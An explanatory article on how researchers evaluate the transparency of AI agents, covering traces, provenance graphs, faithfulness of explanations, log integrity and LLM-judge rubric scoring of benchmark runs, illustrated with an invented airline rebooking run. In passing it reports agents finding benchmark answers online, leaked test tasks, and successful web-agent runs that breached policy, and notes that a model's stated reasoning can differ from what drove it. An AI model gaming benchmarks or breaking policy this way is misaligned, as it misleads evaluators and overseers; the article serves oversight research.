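# How researchers evaluate the transparency of AI agents: comparing logs and explanations across agent benchmarks

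## What there is to explain in an agent's run, and what studies compare

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to what the tools return. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tools may include a web browser, a computer interface or a memory store, and the goal often comes from a user in ordinary language. An agent's final answer seldom shows how the agent reached it, so people who have to trust, debug or audit the agent rely on logs of what it did and explanations of why. Researchers who study agent transparency evaluate how good those logs and explanations are.

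Definitions differ on how much independence an agent must have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* specifies "little to no human oversight" in its glossary. Many agents that researchers study have less independence. In one widely used airline test, for example, the agent must get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes a booking.

### Runs, traces and the software around them

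A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final answer or action. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence:

(s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is its action (such as a tool call) and o_t is the observation it receives (such as the result of a database query). *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), adds that the agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on its current state, and that the next state depends on the old state, the action and the observation. So the same task can produce different runs, and a mistake at step 2 can cause problems at step 6.

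The trace is the recorded sequence of a run's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, where available, reasoning. A log is the stored copy of this record. A trace captures the agent's actions and observations well, but its internal state only in part. A reader can usually recover the text the model was given, but not the computation that turned this text into an action. The trace also does not establish what the agent achieved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by telling the user that a flight is booked. The outcome in this case is whether the reservation exists in the database.

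A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which consists of the tools, prompts and feedback loop around the model. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses "scaffolding" for the resources that enable planning, memory and tool use. Researchers test agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading attempts. A harness is the software that runs agents on the benchmark, records their traces and grades the results. The term "harness" is not used consistently, however. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies it to the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model, and Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness".

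If a tool output is missing from the log, the harness may have failed to record it, or the scaffold may never have passed it to the model. The difference matters when judging the log, because only a fault in the scaffold could have changed what the agent did.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a harness that keeps the two apart. A scaffold plugs in by exposing one function, which takes a task and returns responses, and the harness logs the model calls and tracks their cost. They used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks recur throughout research on agent transparency:

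- τ-bench Airline, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, has 50 customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings through database tools, under a written airline policy.
- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that are simple for people but call for reasoning, web browsing and other tool use.
- *AssistantBench* (2024) has 214 realistic tasks that require an agent to search the open web for information that people need some time to find.
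- SWE-bench gives the agent real problem reports from software projects on GitHub and grades its fixes by running tests; Kapoor and colleagues used a reduced version, SWE-bench Verified Mini.

A grade gives little information about how the agent reached its result. τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct end state, and checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass both checks and still break the policy, for instance if the agent acts without the customer's confirmation.

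### An invented airline run

The run below is a made-up example modeled on τ-bench Airline. In it, a customer wants to move her economy ticket from Friday to Saturday.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the reservation | One economy ticket for Friday |
| 2 | Looks up the fare rules | A change to an economy ticket costs a $60 fee plus any difference in price |
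| 3 | Checks the Friday flight | The airline has moved the departure by four hours and waives the change fee on this reservation |
| 4 | Searches for Saturday flights | A seat that costs $30 more |
| 5 | Quotes the customer $90 and asks for a yes | The customer agrees |
| 6 | Calls the rebooking tool with a charge of $90 | The tool books the seat and takes the money |

The correct charge was $30. The fee rule was right when the agent read it, but step 3 made it outdated, and the agent kept using it. The rebooking tool accepted the amount because it does not check fees. This detail is based on τ-bench, whose tools do not check several airline rules, including the ban on changing basic economy flights and the number of bags a customer must pay for, so the agent has to apply those rules itself.

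A comparison of databases would mark this run as a failure without showing why. A careful reader could make a case for placing the error at step 3, where the agent failed to update, at step 5, where it did the wrong sum, or at step 6, where it took the money.

### What each approach yields

Here, an approach is any way of making a run understandable that a study compares with another. The simplest is the raw log, which contains all six steps with the tools' inputs and outputs, including the waiver and the $90 charge. But one overlooked line is hard to spot in a long log. Kapoor and colleagues collected about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per run.

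A provenance graph breaks the log into items and records how they relate, for instance that a claim rests on a particular tool output. For the airline run, it would connect the $90 charge to the fare rule from step 2 and the price from step 4, and a reader could see that no link leads from the waiver to the charge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, so the kind of link matters too.

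Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers or acts. At step 5, the model might write, "This is an economy ticket, so the $60 fee applies. The new seat costs $30 more. The total is $90." A developer who read this would check the fee first. But Chaduvula and colleagues caution that a model's report of its own reasoning can differ from what drove its behaviour.

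A language model, sometimes the agent itself, can also turn the log into a written narrative. Here it might write that the customer asked to travel on Saturday instead, and that the agent checked the fare rules and available flights and rebooked her for $90, including the standard change fee. This narrative is short and clear, but it omits the waiver, so someone who reads nothing else has no reason to suspect a mistake.

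Rubric flags show whether a run met each criterion on a fixed list, but they don't recount what happened. An LLM judge, a language model that scores traces or explanations in place of a person, often does the marking. Chaduvula and colleagues use six criteria, including valid tool calls, the right choice of tool and consistent tracking of the task's state. The airline run would probably pass on tool calls, because each call was valid in form, and fail on state tracking, for which Chaduvula and colleagues give "stale constraints" as an example. A flag identifies the type of fault, but unless the judge also cites the step, the developer still has to go back to the log.

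Feature-attribution scores come from older work on models that make a single prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters one input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The simple model's weights indicate which features mattered for inputs close to the original.

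Applied to the model's input at step 5, either method might give a high score to the $60 fee and almost none to the waiver. That would be useful to know, but it covers only one step. Explaining the whole run would also require the alternatives open to the agent at each step and a way to combine the scores. When Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with trace rubrics, they applied SHAP to a separate model that predicts success from rubric flags. Such scores describe what tends to accompany failure across many runs, so the airline's developer could not use them to find out what happened in this one.

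### Completeness, faithfulness and usefulness

Raza and colleagues use "transparency" as an umbrella term for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, rationales for users, and support for verification and accountability. When measuring transparency, it is useful to ask separately whether the record is complete, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether the explanation helps a particular reader.

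A run can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the logging software had cut off long tool outputs and lost the waiver at step 3. The narrative would then agree with the log in every detail, but neither would show the overcharge. Or suppose the log is complete and the explanation is accurate down to the last tool input, but the explanation is four pages long and full of database fields. The customer who wants her $60 back could do very little with it.

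Faithfulness has two meanings, and studies do not always make clear which one they test. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", which is faithfulness to the causes of behaviour. An explanation can also be faithful to the recorded events, meaning that everything it says happened did happen and nothing important is missing. Raza and colleagues define the term by reference to the system's actual computation, but the check in their worked example, though sensible, tests agreement with events. It looks at whether cited sources match the retrieved documents and whether the reasoning agrees with the trace.

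The difference matters in the airline run, where two explanations fit the six recorded steps if the trace contains no reasoning about the waiver. The agent may have overlooked the waiver, or it may have considered it but assumed that it did not cover a move to a different day. Checking these explanations against the log cannot show which is correct. A researcher could rerun step 5 many times with a waiver that explicitly covers changes of day. If the charge usually fell to $30, the misreading would become the more likely cause, though a longer waiver might also be harder to miss.

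Tests of what caused a model's decision generally rely on proxies, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

Plausibility, as distinct from both kinds of faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is true. The narrative with its "standard change fee" is plausible but wrong about the events. A correct account of the cause might also strike a reader as odd, for example if the model charged the fee because the fare rule appeared twice in its instructions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and argues that where an interpretation has legal consequences,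 a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

### Who reads the results, and how researchers gather evidence

An explanation that suits one reader may be useless to another. Raza and colleagues distinguish five groups of readers. Users need a plain account and a way to contest the result; the airline customer wants to know why she paid $90 and how to get the excess back. Developers need enough detail to find and fix the fault, which here means steps 2 to 5 and probably other runs with the same pattern. Auditors need reproducible evidence whose origin they can verify. Regulators need documentation and incident records that they can check against the law. Third parties affected by the agent need information about its overall behaviour and some form of recourse.

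Researchers have gathered evidence for these readers in seven main ways, which start with the record itself and move outwards to people and institutions:

1. Formal measures of logs test whether the record is complete, whether its links are correct and whether it is safe from tampering.
2. Rubric scoring of benchmark runs has a judge, usually a language model, mark faults in traces, and relates the marks to success or failure.
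3. Tests with labelled failures start from runs in which the location of the error is known, and ask whether a person or a model can find it from the trace.
4. Graded explanations are written accounts of runs that people or LLM judges score for qualities such as accuracy and clarity.
5. Tests of stated reasoning compare what a model writes with what influences its behaviour, often by changing the input or the reasoning and observing the effect.
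6. Studies with people give participants a log or an explanation and measure what they can do with it.
7. Audits of public documents examine what developers disclose about their agents.

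## Measuring the log itself: completeness, correct links and integrity

Researchers can score a log before anyone uses it to explain anything. For the airline run, a researcher could check whether the log includes every event, whether it connects the events correctly, and whether anyone has changed it since. Judges, developers and auditors all start from the log, so anything missing from it will also be missing from their work.

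Wang and colleagues propose a vocabulary for such checks in their survey of 71 works. In their provenance graphs, some nodes are items with content, such as a tool output or a claim, and others are things that happened, such as a tool call. Nine types of link connect the nodes, and four of them matter most here:

- **Use:** the harness supplied an item to a step.
- **Generate:** a step produced an item.
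- **Depend-on:** the step would have come out differently if the item had been absent or different.
- **Support:** the item's content gives good reason to accept a claim, whether or not the agent ever read it.

In the airline run, step 5 uses the waiver if the harness included step 3's output in the model's input. Even then, the $90 quote does not depend on the waiver if the agent would have quoted $90 without it. The fare rule supports the claim that a $60 fee applies, even though the waiver contradicts that claim.

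### Where a link comes from

Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin. An instrumented link comes from the software that runs the agent. Use and generate links are always instrumented, and anyone can check them against the log. An inferred link comes from a person or model that studies the run afterwards. All depend-on links are inferred, as are support links that an annotator assigns.

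A declared link comes from the agent itself, for example when it cites a source. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind, because an agent may cite a page that does not support its claim, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. They also count a link as declared if a reader takes it from the agent's stated reasoning.

Links of the same type can be either recorded or inferred. If a tool call fails and the harness automatically retries it, the harness can log that the error triggered the retry. But if the model sees the error and decides to try another tool, somebody has to infer what triggered the switch.

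A single accuracy figure for the whole graph would therefore mix a check that anyone can repeat with judgments that reasonable people disagree about. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting separate figures.

### Four measures and what each would need

| Measure | What it asks | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | What share of the events and links that occurred are in the log? | An exhaustive trace of the same run from a reference harness |
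| Dependency coverage | What share of the real causal dependencies does the graph contain? | Replays in which a researcher changes one item at a time |
| Temporal consistency | Do the recorded times and periods of validity fit together? | None outside the graph |
| Provenance accuracy | Are the recorded links the right ones? | Unsettled, because several graphs may be defensible |

Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition for any of the four in the works they surveyed, and no established way to build the reference standards. They collected those works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some definitions. But the gap is consistent with their finding that none of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue provides labels for the full set of links.

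Completeness is hard to measure because researchers can't count missing events from the log alone. The practical method is to run the agent in an artificial or heavily instrumented setting, where a reference harness records everything, and score the ordinary log against that record. The score applies only to the test setting, and a live system with longer tool outputs or more frequent network errors might lose more events.

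Measuring temporal consistency only requires counting contradictions inside the graph, but the score means little without a completeness figure beside it, because losing evidence can improve the score. Suppose the agent notes after step 2 that a $60 fee applies, the waiver at step 3 invalidates the note, and the agent still relies on it at step 5. That counts as one violation. If the log had lost the waiver, the count would fall to zero. The count also depends on someone's judgment that the waiver invalidated the note.

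### Scoring the airline log

Suppose the airline run consists of 20 events. It starts with two inputs, the airline's written policy and the customer's request. Each of the six steps then adds three events: a call to the model, the action the model chose, and the result of that action. Suppose the log contains all of these except the waiver from step 3 and the records of the first two model calls. Counting events alone, trace completeness is 17/20, or 85%.

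A log missing the third model call instead of the waiver would also score 85%, but a reader could use it to find the overcharge.

The log loses a larger share of its links than of its events, because a link is lost when either of its ends is missing. Suppose each model call uses the policy, the request and everything that came back from earlier steps. The number of use links then rises from two at step 1 to seven at step 6, for a total of 27. Six generate links connect the actions to what came back, which brings the total to 33. The missing waiver removes one generate link and three use links, from the model calls at steps 4, 5 and 6. The two missing model calls remove five more. The log therefore contains 24 of the 33 instrumented links, all of them correct.

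For the inferred links, suppose replays establish eight dependencies between the agent's actions and earlier items. An LLM judge reads the log and proposes ten, of which six are correct. For the declared links, suppose annotators find five places where a source in the run supports something the agent said. The agent makes four citations, but two are wrong. For instance, it cites the fare rules for the price of the new seat, when the price came from the flight search.

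Precision is the share of recorded links that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference links that the record contains.

| Origin | Links in the reference | Links recorded | Recorded and correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | 33 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 73% |
| Inferred | 8 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 75% |
| Declared | 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| All together | 46 | 38 | 32 | 84% | 70% |

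The overall precision of 84% is far above the judge's or the agent's, because routine links outnumber theirs. If the harness split its records more finely and so added 100 correct use and generate links, overall precision would rise to 96% without making the judge's or the agent's links any more reliable.

An agent can cite a source correctly and still charge the wrong amount. If it cites the fare rules for the $60 fee, the citation counts as correct because the fare rules do support the fee. The reader needs a link showing that the waiver contradicts the fee, and a log that omits the waiver cannot contain that link.

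### Why there may be no single correct graph

The worked example depended on knowing the right links. Wang and colleagues doubt that a run always has one right set of links, and they identify three points on which annotators may disagree, all of which come up in the airline run. One annotator might treat the fare rules as a single item, while another splits them into clauses. Annotators might also disagree about whether the $90 quote depends on the reservation record, which was in the model's context at step 5 but perhaps no longer needed, and about whether that record prompted the agent to check the Friday flight or the agent had planned to check it from the start.

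If a researcher requires an exact match with one annotator's graph, the score measures agreement with that annotator as much as it measures the system's quality. Wang and colleagues offer three remedies but don't say which one the field should adopt.

One approach is to list every graph that fits the trace under stated conventions and accept a system's output if it matches any of them. This is fair to systems that make a defensible choice, but the list grows quickly, since three independent two-way disagreements give eight acceptable graphs. The scoring is also pass or fail, so a system that gets one link wrong out of 40 receives the same result as one that gets 30 wrong.

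Researchers can also score individual links against all those the annotators proposed, weighting each link by the number of annotators who proposed it. Suppose three annotators all connect the $90 quote to the fare rules and to the price of the Saturday seat, and one of them also connects it to the airline's policy. A system that finds the two unanimous links has a weighted recall of 6/7, or 86%. A system that finds the fare rules and the policy but misses the price has 4/7, or 57%. Without weights, both would score 67%. To calculate precision, the researcher must also choose how heavily to penalise a link that no annotator proposed, because it has no weight.

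The remaining option is to score against a minimal sufficient graph, which keeps only the links needed to explain the agent's outputs under replay. This avoids disputes about redundant links but omits some real causes. If the $60 fee appeared in both the policy and the fare rules, and either was enough to produce the charge, the minimal graph would include only one of them. A developer who relied on the graph might correct that copy and find that the agent still charged the fee.

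Link-by-link scoring seems the most useful of the three for comparing systems, since it gives partial credit and shows which type of link a system gets wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers using any of the three must also report how far the annotators agreed, because that agreement limits the score any system can reach. They acknowledge that their own survey does not meet this standard, since they coded the surveyed systems without an independent second coder and report no agreement figure.

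### What finer logging cannot show

More logging can fix a poor score caused by events that the harness missed, but it cannot show causal dependence. The log of the airline run can show that the model had the fare rules in its input at step 5, and a more detailed log could add the exact sentence, the position of each token and the time in milliseconds. Neither would show whether the quote would have been different without the fare rules, because both record only the run that included them.

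To answer it, a researcher has to create the other run. In a replay with ablation, the researcher restores the input that the model had at step 5, removes or changes one item, runs the step again and compares the results. If the quote falls from $90 to $30 when the fee rule is removed, the quote depended on the rule. Researchers can also look for such influence with information-flow tracking, which labels data and follows the labels through the run. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers with a limited budget to keep logging at the step level and spend the rest on replay tools and a protocol for annotators. This advice holds only if the step-level log contains the model's full input, version and settings, because the step can't be replayed without them.

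Wang and colleagues say that checking links by replay takes one replay per candidate link, or 27 replays for the 27 use links in the airline run. The real number would probably be much higher, because an agent's runs also vary when nobody changes anything. Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, gave a calculator agent built on GPT-4o 50 problems and ran each of them five times. They drew each run as a graph and counted the edits needed to turn one graph into another, averaged over all pairs of runs on the same problem. On purely mathematical expressions, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the execution flow averaged 63%, although accuracy did not vary between repeats. A different path after one replay may therefore be due to chance. With 20 reruns for each of the 27 links, the researcher would need 540 model calls,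 plus unchanged reruns for comparison. Newer models may vary more or less than GPT-4o did.

Replay can also miss causes. If the fee appears in two places, removing either copy leaves the charge at $90, so a researcher who removes one item at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Dependency coverage, in turn, does not identify dependencies that should have existed but didn't. The fault in the airline run is that the quote did not depend on the waiver, and dependency coverage does not lower a graph's score for correctly omitting that link.

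Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want the record to support a stronger claim still, namely how much each company or person contributed to a harm. Their position paper starts from cases in which every component passes its own safety review but the combination breaks a rule, so that each party can blame another. They ask for records that make contributions measurable, that trace them to parties, and that are available early enough to stop a run. They define the contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

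κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose the overcharge happens in 80% of reruns. It never happens if the supplier of the rebooking tool makes the tool check fees, and it happens in 10% of reruns if the agent's developer adds an instruction to look for waivers. The supplier's contribution is then 0.8 and the developer's 0.7.

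These add up to 1.5, because either party could have prevented most of the harm alone. Hu and colleagues therefore turn the contributions into shares of responsibility that sum to one. They count a party only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and they assign any remainder to institutions such as standards bodies. The result still depends on how the analyst neutralises a decision. For example, the supplier's value would differ depending on whether the analyst assumes a tool that rejects wrong charges or one that only warns about them. An agent's log also contains little evidence of what the supplier could have foreseen, so that evidence has to come from other documents.

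Hu and colleagues accept that κ cannot be observed directly or estimated from raw logs alone. To show that estimating it is feasible, they trained monitors to predict from the beginning of a run whether it would fail. On four agent benchmarks, all the trained monitors did better than random scoring. One monitor sorted web-browsing runs into readable states and assigned a failure risk of 52% to a repetitive click loop and 9% to productive backtracking.

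These warnings are useful but don't meet the definition. A failure prediction can at best estimate Pr[ω | τ], which leaves out what would have happened without a particular party's decisions. For example, a badly designed website could cause both the repeated clicks and the failure. Hu and colleagues also trace a misaligned search query to the developer of the agent's search skill, but that connection is their interpretation, since the monitor didn't measure it.

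### What current schemas record

A log's schema determines which events and links it can contain, and so limits what anyone can score. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, agent operations and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model span represents a call in which the model generates a response or requests a tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool.

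For the airline run, this could produce one agent span containing six model spans and five tool spans. Step 5 needs no tool span because the agent only sends a message. The nesting shows which operation ran as part of which, and when. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude time order from their link types because one event can follow another without depending on it, so a tool span just after a model span may suggest cause and effect but doesn't establish it.

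The conventions are also still changing. Moshkovich and colleagues found in 2025 that they focused largely on model calls. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists later additions, including tool definitions in version 1.38, MCP in 1.39, retrieval in 1.40 and workflows in 1.41. Version 1.37 had already renamed the field for the model's provider and changed how chat history is recorded. Greptime also reports that separate events for each message had produced too many entries in long conversations and were painful to query, which shows that more detail can make a log harder to use.

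OpenTelemetry asks developers whose tools follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep their default output and let users opt in to the newer format. Two logs can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but differ in their field names and events, so a completeness score should be reported with the version. Boyu Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. The conventions still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

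W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, comes from the study of data rather than software monitoring. It describes entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible), with relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". Wang and colleagues use these relations unchanged in their own vocabulary. But PROV's "used" records only that an activity consumed something. PROV also doesn't compare the content of two items, so it has no relation to show that one supports or contradicts the other.

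In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV to language-model agents. Their software records each prompt and response, the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, and each tool execution, and links these records to the rest of the workflow. They demonstrate it on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses control settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If a layer comes out badly, an engineer can follow the links back to the prompts and sensor data behind the decision. Souza and colleagues were still developing the live connection between the sensors and the simulation. They also want to use the graph to identify which input led an agent to a decision. The links can narrow the candidates, but establishing which of them mattered would require replaying the run.

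*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) divides the log by source. Operational records cover calls to the agent's methods, with their timing and results. Cognitive records contain prompts, completions and any reasoning the model separates from its answer. Contextual records cover contact with outside systems such as databases and web services. All three share identifiers, so a reader can trace a database query to the method call that caused it.

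Several design choices in AgentTrace can make its logs incomplete. The software wraps the agent's public methods, so the operational log may miss activity elsewhere in the code. The wrapper stores summaries of arguments and results, and a summary of step 3 could easily omit the waiver. Contextual records go mainly to OpenTelemetry, and copying them to the local log file is optional, so an auditor who receives only that file may not see the database traffic. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for an airline that wants to keep serving customers, but a run can finish normally with gaps in its log.

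| Schema | Main contents | Links | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Model calls, agent and workflow invocations, tool executions | Which operation ran inside which | In development; no official release from the new repository as of August 21, 2026 |
| W3C PROV | Data, processes and those responsible for them | Use, generation, derivation, responsibility | Published in 2013 |
| PROV-AGENT | Prompts, responses, model settings, tool executions, workflow data | PROV relations across the whole workflow | Research software, 2025 |
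| AgentTrace | Method calls, reasoning text, contact with outside systems | Shared identifiers and nesting | Research software, 2026 |

These schemas mostly provide the links that Wang and colleagues call instrumented. A team that adopts one can work on event completeness straight away, but it still needs replays to establish dependence and annotators to judge support.

### Cost, privacy and tampering

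Logging takes time and storage space, though text needs little storage. At about four characters per token, the model calls that Kapoor and colleagues logged average less than half a megabyte per run and total about 10 gigabytes. Screenshots and large tool outputs would add to this.

There is less evidence on delay. AlSayyad and colleagues describe their overhead as minimal because a successful call usually creates two events and the software exports records in batches in the background, but they report no timings. Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that provenance requirements slow deployment and favour rich companies. They argue that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the burden of keeping records would, citing research on public acceptance of self-driving cars, but they do not measure that burden.

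Measuring how logging affects an agent's cost and execution time requires many runs. In the calculator experiment by Moshkovich and colleagues, the coefficient of variation between identical runs on the mathematical problems was 43% for cost and 45% for execution time. The difference between one run with logging and one without would mostly reflect this variation.

Privacy matters more as logs become more complete. The airline log contains the customer's booking and payment, and Wang and colleagues note that traces may also hold passwords, confidential documents and long-term memories about users. They call for encryption, access controls, and limits on what developers record and how long they keep it. Each of these measures can make the log less complete for some readers. An auditor who receives a log without tool arguments could confirm that the agent called the rebooking tool, but not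 that it charged $90.

The airline also has a motive to alter the log if the customer complains. Wang and colleagues distinguish records that are only logged from tamper-evident records, which show any later change, and attested records, which add a guarantee that an outside party can verify. They found no report of tamper evidence, signatures or attestation in the published descriptions of the agent systems they mapped, though some systems may have protections that their descriptions omit. AgentTrace's log files are append-only, so the software adds records without overwriting old ones, but this alone does not stop someone who holds the file from editing it.

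Signing a whole trace to protect it from tampering takes substantial resources and may expose sensitive content to whoever checks the signature. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to commit to the structure, meaning the events, their links and their order. For example, the airline could give a third party a short cryptographic fingerprint of that structure at the end of each run. If the airline later deleted the waiver event or moved it after the payment, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the third party could detect the change without seeing the customer's data. But a fingerprint of the structure alone would not reveal a change from "$90" to "$30" inside an event. To catch that, the fingerprint has to cover the content too, and the auditor then needs the original content to check it, which privacy rules may forbid.

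Integrity is also separate from correctness. An attested log can still contain a wrong link made by an LLM judge. If the harness never recorded the waiver, the signature on the airline's log would still be valid, but the customer would have no evidence that she had overpaid.

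## Scoring benchmark runs from their logs

Researchers most often study an agent's recorded runs by having an LLM judge score each trace against a rubric, then comparing the scores of successful and failed runs. This method is cheap enough to use on thousands of runs, and researchers have used it to find faults that were not visible in pass rates. It is much less reliable for explaining why runs fail, because the judge can misread a trace, and a fault that is common in failed runs may not have caused the failures.

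### From a harness to a flag

Kapoor and colleagues describe each stage of this process for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose 21,730 runs cost about $40,000:

1. The harness gives each task its own isolated environment, usually a virtual machine in the cloud. Hundreds of these machines can work at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.
2. While the agent works, a logging library called Weave captures every model call and tool call, with its settings and token use. The harness tags each call with the task's identifier, so a researcher can later gather the calls of one run into one trace.
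3. When the agent finishes, the harness grades its answer by the benchmark's own rule and records the accuracy and cost.
4. The researchers strip out redundant entries and upload the traces to Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce in which language models search and label traces.
5. For each benchmark, they write a simple question on each of six topics: broken instructions, tool failures, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, verification and cheating. They try the question out and tighten it, usually until it has become a decision tree in plain language.
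6. GPT-5 applies the finished rubric to every trace. The researchers download its labels and compare them with the grades.

The airline rubric for broken instructions flags a run if the final tool call uses the right tool with a wrong argument. The invented airline run meets this condition because it correctly called the rebooking tool but passed it the wrong amount, $90.

Problems in the first three stages can look like faults in the agent. If a model provider rejects a call because it has received too many at once, and the scaffold does not retry, the harness may record a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues also found that one provider, Together AI, had moved its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the service's name, so two logs that name the same model can come from different versions.

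The analysis revealed several problems that the grades did not show. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the benchmark's own answers online. On τ-bench Airline, an agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they discovered this, and dropping the agent reduced their sample from 2,184 traces to 1,634.

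One confirmed case is enough to establish a leak like this. Rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how the researchers worded each rubric. The table shows four of the results, including some from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research.

| Flag and benchmark | What the rubric counts | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
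|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure, AssistantBench | The same navigation action failing at least twice in a row, with no change of approach | 32% | 25% |
| Tool failure, SciCode | Any error in a tool call | 98% | 100% |
| Tool failure, CORE-Bench | Misuse of a tool, apart from limits of the environment | 90% | 84% |
| Environmental obstacle, AssistantBench | A crash that left the run without a final answer | 56% | 2% |

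The tool-error rates on SciCode and AssistantBench differ by a factor of three, but they can't be compared directly because a single error counts on SciCode, while only a repeated one counts on AssistantBench. In the last row, obstacles are about 25 times as common in failed runs, mostly because of how they are defined, since a run without a final answer could hardly have scored.

The good habits are also hard to interpret. Runs in which the agent verified its work were between 1.1 and 1.9 times as likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Verification may help, or the agent may have more room to verify on easy tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether correcting a fault would have made a run succeed or only exposed the next fault. To find out, they would need to replay runs with the error corrected, which they could not afford. They could also afford only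 one run per task in most evaluations.

They checked a sample of the judge's flags by hand, for one rubric on each of three benchmarks, and confirmed between 87% and 100% of them. They did not measure how many faults the judge missed.

### Three ways a pass rate can mislead

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this kind of work in a position paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Two of them work at Transluce, which makes Docent. The team read hundreds of public logs, grouped the problems they found, and compared the groups with reports by organisations that test AI models. They describe three threats to the credibility of a benchmark score.

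- **Internal validity:** the score may not reflect what the agent can do. An agent that copies a published answer scores too high. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers made Claude Opus 4.5 score 17% too low.
- **External validity:** the ability may not carry over to real use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the software fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests.
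- **Safety:** the agent may reach the right result by unacceptable means. In one study of web agents, nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a breach of policy.

These examples show that each threat is real but not how common it is, because Kirgis and colleagues searched for problems rather than sampling benchmarks at random.

They give four principles of method. An evaluator should first decide which threat to examine, since this determines which errors matter. Someone searching for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can check every alarm by hand, so they should worry mainly about missed cases. But someone estimating how much a behaviour affects success needs to control both missed cases and false alarms.

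Second, the evaluator should confirm that the log contains what the judge needs. A judge cannot tell whether an agent broke the fare rules if the log leaves out those rules. Third, the evaluator should test the rubric against human labels, preferably on traces that weren't used to write it.

The fourth principle is to measure how labels relate to outcomes. The evaluator should first measure how often the label appears in successful and failed runs, then calculate the ratio of success rates with and without it. With larger samples, a regression can account for differences between models and tasks. Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims without an experiment. They also note that if a supposed fault appears more often in successful runs, the rubric may be badly written, something else may be causing the outcome, or the benchmark may be flawed.

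### pass^k and the faulty airline tasks

They demonstrate the principles on τ-bench Airline with 13 models. Results on this benchmark often use a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and succeeds in cᵢ of them. With T tasks in total, the estimate is

pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

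where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction for each task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, there are 56 ways to pick five attempts and six of those picks contain only successes, so the task contributes 11%.

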